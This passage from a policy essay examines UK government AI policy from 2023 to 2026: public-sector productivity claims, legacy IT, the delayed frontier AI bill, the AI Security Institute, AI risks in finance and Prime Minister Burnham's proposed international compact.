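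The institute's own small study of transcription tools in social work showed how hard it is to value saved time. Social workers thought the tools, which wrote up their meetings, could make their work faster and better and leave more time for the people they supported, but the time they spent checking the transcripts varied a great deal. Some managers implied that they would use the saved time to give each social worker more cases.

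Larger caseloads would raise productivity if it were measured only by the number of cases. But as Parker pointed out, productivity could fall if the extra cases caused stress, pushed staff to leave or reduced the time spent on quality and safety. Official statistics try to account for this by measuring the quality of public services as well as the quantity, which a survey of minutes saved cannot do.

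Parker found some grounds for optimism in the social work study, and welcomed the government's investment in new research methods and the AI Economics Institute. Civil Service World's *Public sector AI productivity claims 'require more robust evidence'* quoted Davies as saying that policy needed "rigorous research and clear-eyed assessments" of public benefit and value for money. The DWP had already taken a step towards this before the briefing by using a comparison group.

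### Old systems and poor data

Many public bodies would have to replace or repair older technology before AI could save them much money, because AI tools need searchable records and systems they can connect to. The National Audit Office's *Digital transformation in government* (2023) noted that all frontline police forces still used the Police National Computer, introduced in 1974, as their main database of criminal records. The UK Parliament's Public Accounts Committee found in *Government services* that old systems were a major source of cost and made it harder to collect and analyse data.

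The committee wanted DSIT to identify within six months which systems to tackle first. The department would not commit to that, explaining in its *Letter from the Department of Science, Innovation and Technology* (2026) that its 2024 data were incomplete and that the severity of a system's problems was a poor guide to how inefficient it made a service. This is a reasonable objection to a ranking, but it also meant the government did not know where replacing old technology would save the most.

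Progress elsewhere was also slow. Mian (2026), in *Letter from the Permanent Secretary*, postponed five of the committee's recommendations on AI in government, citing limited resources and reorganisation, and delayed better measurement of old technology until autumn 2026. The government aimed to raise the share of civil servants in digital, data and cyber roles from 5% to 10% by 2030.

*Rewiring the state*, a harsher report published by the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee in June 2026, named "hype" as one of four barriers to digital government and gave the unsupported £45 billion claim as its example. The other barriers were old systems, dependence on a few suppliers such as Microsoft and Palantir, and reliance on overseas providers. The public sector was spending £26 billion a year on digital technology, and the committee found the accounts too fragmented to show what the money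 achieved.

### Pilots closed and projects expanded

In spring 2026 DSIT closed several of its own AI pilots to concentrate on replacing outdated systems. They included Redbox, which helped officials summarise policy and prepare briefings; Parlex, which searched parliamentary debates; and tools for Citizens Advice advisers and pharmacists. Ian Murray, the digital government minister, said the pilots had worked but newer, widely available products had overtaken several of them (Global Government Forum, *UK closes AI pilots amid ‘strategic changes’ to prioritise legacy tech overhaul*, 2026). That is plausible because commercial AI has improved quickly, and buying a better product can be cheaper than maintaining an in-house one. Murray kept Extract, which digitises old planning documents, and Consult, which analyses responses to public consultations.

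Tech Monitor reported that the DWP had dropped six AI prototypes, including two that its annual report had presented as successes, after problems with scaling, reliability and testing.

The Government Digital Service (GDS) paper *What we learned from the Prime Minister’s AI Exemplars programme* (2026) acknowledged in June that departments could run good pilots but found it slow and expensive to expand them. Teams struggled to show value early, get through procurement and prepare their data, and departments kept repeating the same work. GDS decided to support fewer, larger projects and tackle the shared obstacles centrally.

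It could also point to tools in wide use. AI had summarised more than 150,000 meetings for the probation service, and an NHS fund for AI diagnostics had supported millions of scans and helped shorten waits for results. If each probation summary saved half an hour, the total would be 75,000 hours, or about 46 full-time staff for a year. That would help an overstretched service, though GDS did not say whether the summaries had lowered any budget. The government has since announced more money for AI diagnostics across the NHS and a national AI tutoring programme for schools.

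## The promised frontier AI law and the Bletchley safety agenda

Most of the AI tools that Reeves wanted firms and public bodies to adopt run on models from a few companies. Before the 2024 election, Labour promised to regulate those companies by law, but it had not introduced a bill when Reeves left office two years later. Critics saw this as a retreat from the safety agenda the previous government launched at Bletchley Park.

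### What governments agreed at Bletchley

Rishi Sunak, then the Conservative Prime Minister, hosted the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023. The European Union and 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed the Bletchley Declaration, which created no legal duties. The signatories recognised that frontier AI could cause serious or even catastrophic harm, through deliberate misuse or because people could not control it, and agreed to work together to understand the risks.

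On the second day a smaller group of governments, without China, agreed with leading AI companies that governments should help test new models before and after release. This agreement was also voluntary. Sunak set up the AI Safety Institute to do Britain's share of the testing. It grew out of a taskforce he had given £100 million earlier that year.

Sunak left legislation out on purpose. He had said the week before that Britain would not rush to regulate, because governments could not write sensible laws for something they did not yet understand. Without legislation, the institute could examine a model only if the developer allowed it, and could not stop a release whatever it found.

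Labour promised to change this in its 2024 manifesto, which LabourList's *AI superintelligence regulation is what we owe voters of this generation* quotes as offering "binding regulation on the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models". The King's Speech that July said only that the government would seek to establish appropriate legislation. In November 2024 Peter Kyle, the technology secretary, said the law would make the companies' voluntary testing commitments binding and give the institute independence from ministers.

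### The turn to growth in early 2025

In the AI Opportunities Action Plan of January 2025, Matt Clifford wanted every regulator to publish a yearly account of how it had enabled innovation and growth through AI. He suggested that ministers could consider a central body with a higher tolerance for risk if regulators still held AI back. Just Security's *Throwing Caution to the Wind* quoted a lawyer at Pinsent Masons who thought that regulators who put people's rights ahead of innovation might be "sidelined and overridden". The essay concluded that innovation now took priority over regulation.

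That criticism is slightly overstated. A yearly report does not stop a regulator from enforcing the law, and Clifford also wanted the government to fund more AI expertise among regulators and keep expanding the AI Safety Institute. But he did not ask regulators to report the harms they had prevented as well, so the pressure on them was only to promote AI-driven growth.

In February 2025 the UK and the United States refused to sign the declaration of the Paris AI summit, which about 60 other countries backed, including China. The UK government said the text lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not deal properly with national security. The refusal is weaker evidence of a retreat from the Bletchley agenda than it looks, because the Paris declaration was mostly about making AI inclusive and sustainable and contained less about catastrophic risk than the Bletchley declaration.

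A few days later Kyle renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute (AISI). It would focus on dangers such as chemical and biological weapons, cyber-attacks and crime, and would not work on bias or freedom of speech. Kyle said its work would not otherwise change.

Meanwhile, the government kept delaying the frontier AI bill. Newspapers reported that month that ministers had held it back partly to stay aligned with Donald Trump's administration. By June 2025 they reported that Kyle wanted a broader bill that also covered copyright and would take at least another year.

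### What the critics wanted instead

The Ada Lovelace Institute was mainly concerned about AI already in use. Michael Birtwistle, an associate director there, objected to ministers explicitly excluding bias from AISI's remit. A biased system can wrongly deny somebody a job or a benefit without being especially powerful. Full Fact, a fact-checking charity, warned that refusing to sign the Paris summit declaration could damage Britain's reputation on AI safety.

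ControlAI, a campaign group, was more worried about superintelligence, meaning AI that is smarter than people. Its *Campaign Statement* asked the government to keep its promise of binding rules for the most powerful systems. It argued that specialised AI could boost growth and public services, but that superintelligent AI would endanger national and global security. The group also had parliamentary lawyers write a complete draft bill, which it took to Downing Street.

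About 120 politicians have signed the statement, including Viscount Camrose, an AI minister under Sunak, and Lord Browne, a former Labour defence secretary. Just over a quarter sit in the Scottish, Welsh or Northern Irish legislatures, so fewer than 90 could vote on a bill at Westminster. The statement was also easy to sign, because it asked the government to do what it had already promised and didn't specify what the law should contain.

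One Labour backer of the campaign went further in LabourList and called for a law against pursuing superintelligence, with AISI as the likely regulator. The writer thought Britain deserved "the right kind" of growth but could not safely get it from AI without regulating the most advanced systems. The writer argued that a ban would steer companies from systems meant to outcompete people towards tools that help them.

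This answers Reeves on her own terms, because it treats regulation as a way of getting useful AI. But it depends on a workable legal distinction between useful and dangerous systems. A general-purpose model that writes software for a bank may also be good at finding security flaws or helping to build its successor. The manifesto had avoided part of this difficulty by promising to regulate a few companies rather than ban a type of AI.

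Alex Sobel, a Labour MP who signed ControlAI's statement, tried to legislate through a private member's bill. Such bills seldom become law unless ministers give them parliamentary time, so they are usually more useful for putting pressure on a government than for changing the law directly.

### How much of this was Reeves's doing

Few of these critics addressed Reeves. Just Security criticised Starmer and Kyle, and ControlAI lobbied the Prime Minister. Kyle's department was responsible for the bill, and the reported reasons for the delay (relations with Washington and the dispute over copyright) were not mainly Treasury business. Reeves shared responsibility for the Cabinet's collective decisions, but nobody has shown that she blocked the bill.

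She does not seem to have pressed for it either. In the Mais Lecture, Reeves spoke of facing the risks openly and "building the right safeguards", but proposed none for the developers of frontier models. She mentioned AISI once, as an example to follow in setting up the AI Economics Institute.

Reeves's June 2025 Spending Review is the best evidence in her favour. It gave AISI £240 million, more than twice what Sunak had put into the original taskforce, or about £80 million a year if spread over the three years of the day-to-day settlement. The total was about half the maximum she set aside for backing British AI companies. Reeves was therefore paying for the voluntary system from Bletchley while the government put off making it compulsory.

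Reeves was more active in changing how regulators behaved. In January 2025, ministers replaced the chair of the Competition and Markets Authority with Doug Gurr, a former head of Amazon's UK business. Reeves defended the change as a way to get someone who shared the government's growth mission. In the Mais Lecture she said she did not believe in "deregulation-as-ideology", but would change rules where evidence showed they held back competition or productive investment.

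The Growth Labs applied this idea to new technology through temporary rule changes. Suppose a rule requires a professional to check every case, and a company believes its AI system can safely handle the simple ones. A Growth Lab could relax the rule for a limited trial, and regulators could then use the results to decide whether to change it for everyone.

Such a trial could produce better evidence than an argument about hypothetical harms, but the people involved would have less protection while it lasted. Their protection would depend on which rules had to stay in force and who could end a trial. Reeves promised that the tests would be safe but addressed neither point. The labs were for testing applications of AI, and they would not have weakened controls on frontier developers because Britain had no frontier AI law to relax.

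### AI in finance

In finance, Reeves's own department had powers over AI and faced direct criticism for not using them. In *Artificial intelligence in financial services*, published on 20 January 2026, the House of Commons Treasury Committee accused the Treasury, the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) of taking a "wait-and-see" approach. The committee thought this exposed consumers and the financial system to potentially serious harm, according to City AM's *UK financial system exposed to 'serious harm' from AI risks*. Its chair, Meg Hillier, was not confident that the system was ready for a major AI incident.

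The MPs worried that opaque systems might refuse customers credit or insurance, and that banks depended on the same few technology companies. They wanted the Bank of England and the FCA to run stress tests for AI-related shocks. They also wanted the FCA to publish practical guidance on consumer protection and on which managers were accountable when AI caused harm.

The committee's third recommendation was that the Treasury designate the major AI and cloud providers under the Critical Third Parties Regime by the end of 2026. The regime lets the Treasury designate companies that supply essential services to the financial sector, which gives the Bank and the FCA powers to investigate them and enforce rules. Professional Paraplanner's *Government failure to manage AI risks exposes UK to ‘serious harm’* reported that the regime had existed for more than a year without a single designation.

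This was the closest thing Reeves had to a law on AI companies. Financial rules normally apply to the bank that uses a model, not the company that built it. Designation would regulate the supplier directly, but only for risks to financial services. It would not cover, for example, the risk that the same model might help someone make a weapon.

Asked in Parliament about the risks of the current approach, the Treasury minister Livermore (2026), in *Financial Services*, began by calling safe AI adoption a major strategic opportunity that could power growth. Financial Institutions News' *Regulators reject AI “wait and see” criticism* (2026) reported that all three bodies rejected the committee's description in fuller replies in April, and that the Treasury said it supported safe adoption, "not adoption at any cost".

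The Treasury argued that existing rules already required firms to manage the risks of technology, including AI. According to Regulation Tomorrow's *TSC publishes regulator responses to its report on AI in financial services* (2026), the Treasury was gathering evidence on which suppliers to designate and expected to make its first decisions that year. That timing was close to what the committee had asked for, but the Treasury had left its power to designate suppliers unused for more than a year while promoting AI in the sector.

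The Bank was better able to answer the criticism that it was waiting, because it had already taken some steps. In 2023 it had issued principles, which took account of AI, for managing the risks of banks' models, and it had made AI a supervisory priority for 2026. It was also working with other countries on simulations of AI agents trading in markets. If many agents sell at once when prices fall, they can turn a small fall into a large one.

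The Bank's Financial Policy Committee had asked for more work on AI agents in payments as well as in financial markets. Two months after the Bank reported this, Reeves cited payments by AI agents as an example of the innovation she wanted to help bring to market. Her aim is compatible with the committee's if the safety work finishes first, but she was encouraging a use of AI that the regulators were still studying.

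### The case for the government's approach

Ministers' main defence was that Britain already regulated AI through the bodies responsible for each kind of use. An employer who discriminates with an AI system still breaks equality law, and a hospital that uses AI remains responsible for its patients. The government could also fill particular gaps, as when it announced it would extend the Online Safety Act to AI chatbots. This approach allows different rules for a medical tool and a shopping assistant, and avoids a general law that might soon be out of date.

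It works less well for harm that begins with the developer. *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), published in September by the Joint Committee on Human Rights, a committee of MPs and peers, after more than 70 written submissions, described the law as "patchy and confused". The committee found that powerful developers could pass liability to the organisations using their systems, even though those organisations were often less able to spot or fix a fault. For example, a council that buys a biased system can stop using it but usually cannot retrain the underlying model.

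Ministers could also point out that AISI had kept its staff, money and testing work under its new name. The House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) praised the institute as a global leader in security research. But the committee also found two problems that more money could not solve. Voluntary cooperation did not guarantee access to new models before release, or action when AISI and a company disagreed about whether a model was safe.

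Both sides said people would have to trust AI before they adopted it widely. The Ada Lovelace Institute and the Alan Turing Institute published a survey in 2025 in which 72% of the public said laws and regulation would make them more comfortable with AI, up from 62% about two years earlier. The business committee argued that Britain would not get the full economic benefit of AI unless it managed the risks better. The lack of a frontier law has not stopped adoption, since the share of firms using AI doubled in two years without one. It may do more to hold back the extensive use that Reeves needed, which few firms have reached, but nobody has measured this.

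Some critics thought governments were already too cautious. At the Paris summit, US Vice President JD Vance said that "hand-wringing about safety" would not win the AI future and warned that too much regulation could kill the industry. In finance, an FCA executive told the Treasury Committee that the existing regime had "enough regulatory bite" to make new AI rules unnecessary, City AM reported. Opponents of new rules also argued that, because Britain is a small part of the world market, a company facing expensive obligations there could release its products elsewhere first.

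A British law would have limited reach because most of the strongest models come from American and Chinese companies. Once a developer has published a model's weights, the numbers that make it work, nobody can reliably withdraw them. A law could still set conditions for selling in Britain and cover work done there, including at Google DeepMind's London headquarters, but it could not by itself control training in California.

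### What Burnham changed

Andy Burnham gave frontier AI far more attention than Starmer had. He abolished the technology department and moved its work to a new Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade. His AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, attended Cabinet. At the United Nations in September 2026, Burnham offered Britain as an "honest broker" for global standards on frontier AI, hours after Trump had said he would resist attempts to rein in the technology (Hits Radio, *Burnham says AI safety should be an issue for governments*). But Wingate (2026), in *Burnham urged to back international call for tougher AI rules*, reported that the UK had not signed a Finnish-led declaration calling for AI to remain under human control.

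Narayan was in no hurry to legislate and said he would not "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill". According to *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026), he claimed that Britain had already effectively banned superintelligence, because the country lacked the power and data centres to build it and because copyright law made it illegal to develop a frontier language model.

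John Buyers, a lawyer at CMS, told Breese that Narayan was overstating the law. Training on unlicensed material may lead to a civil claim from the owners, but that is not a ban on training. The point about data centres was not reassuring either, because the government had spent two years trying to build more of them. Neither obstacle would stop people in Britain from using a dangerous model built abroad.

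Parliamentary pressure grew in September, when the Joint Committee on Human Rights, now chaired by Sobel, called for an AI bill, a single AI regulator and a ban on the most dangerous uses. It found that the government had focused on growth, though it had taken important steps on some risks, especially those to national security. The committee saw no conflict between growth and regulation, and quoted a witness who said, "The only growth worth having is one that protects human rights."

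The business committee, reporting on 18 November, was more concerned with frontier models. It found ten gaps in the UK's safety framework, including the lack of:

- a legal right for the state to examine models;
- compulsory reporting of incidents;
- controls on models that companies use internally before release;
- a power to restrict or halt deployment;
- proper protection for whistleblowers.

A law that filled these gaps would make the Bletchley commitments binding and go beyond them. Companies now use their own models to help build the next ones, so a check just before public release may come too late. The committee wanted developers to have a legal duty to prevent harm, and supported both domestic law and an international convention.

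On 30 November 2026 Burnham told the Liaison Committee, made up of Commons committee chairs, that humans must always keep control of AI. He read from an AISI letter warning that AI capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control them, though the institute was "highly uncertain" about this. He also credited Sunak with creating AISI during the exchange, which Byrne (2026) published in *Today’s AI debate with Andy Burnham*.

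Burnham proposed a "Manchester Compact" for the G20 group of large economies, which Britain will chair in 2027. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) listed the compact's four principles: human control, openness about risks and incidents, independent checks on developers, and AI that serves the public good. Burnham would also chair a new Cabinet committee on AI. He still expected AI to bring large gains in health and productivity, so he had not abandoned Reeves's hopes for it.

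Burnham was less definite about a law. When MPs asked about an AI bill, he indicated that international principles should come first, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). Ten days earlier, in its reply to the human rights committee, the government had again stressed the role of existing regulators. Burnham pointed to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill as a way to add some requirements, but accepted that it did not cover the wider problem.

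A good reason to seek agreement abroad first is that a shared standard would bind more of the companies that matter and give them less reason to avoid Britain. But a domestic law could also strengthen Burnham's negotiating position by showing other governments how such rules might work. He hopes to agree the compact in November 2027, but has acknowledged that governments may need to act sooner. If the government holds the bill until the summit, it will come more than three years after Labour promised it.
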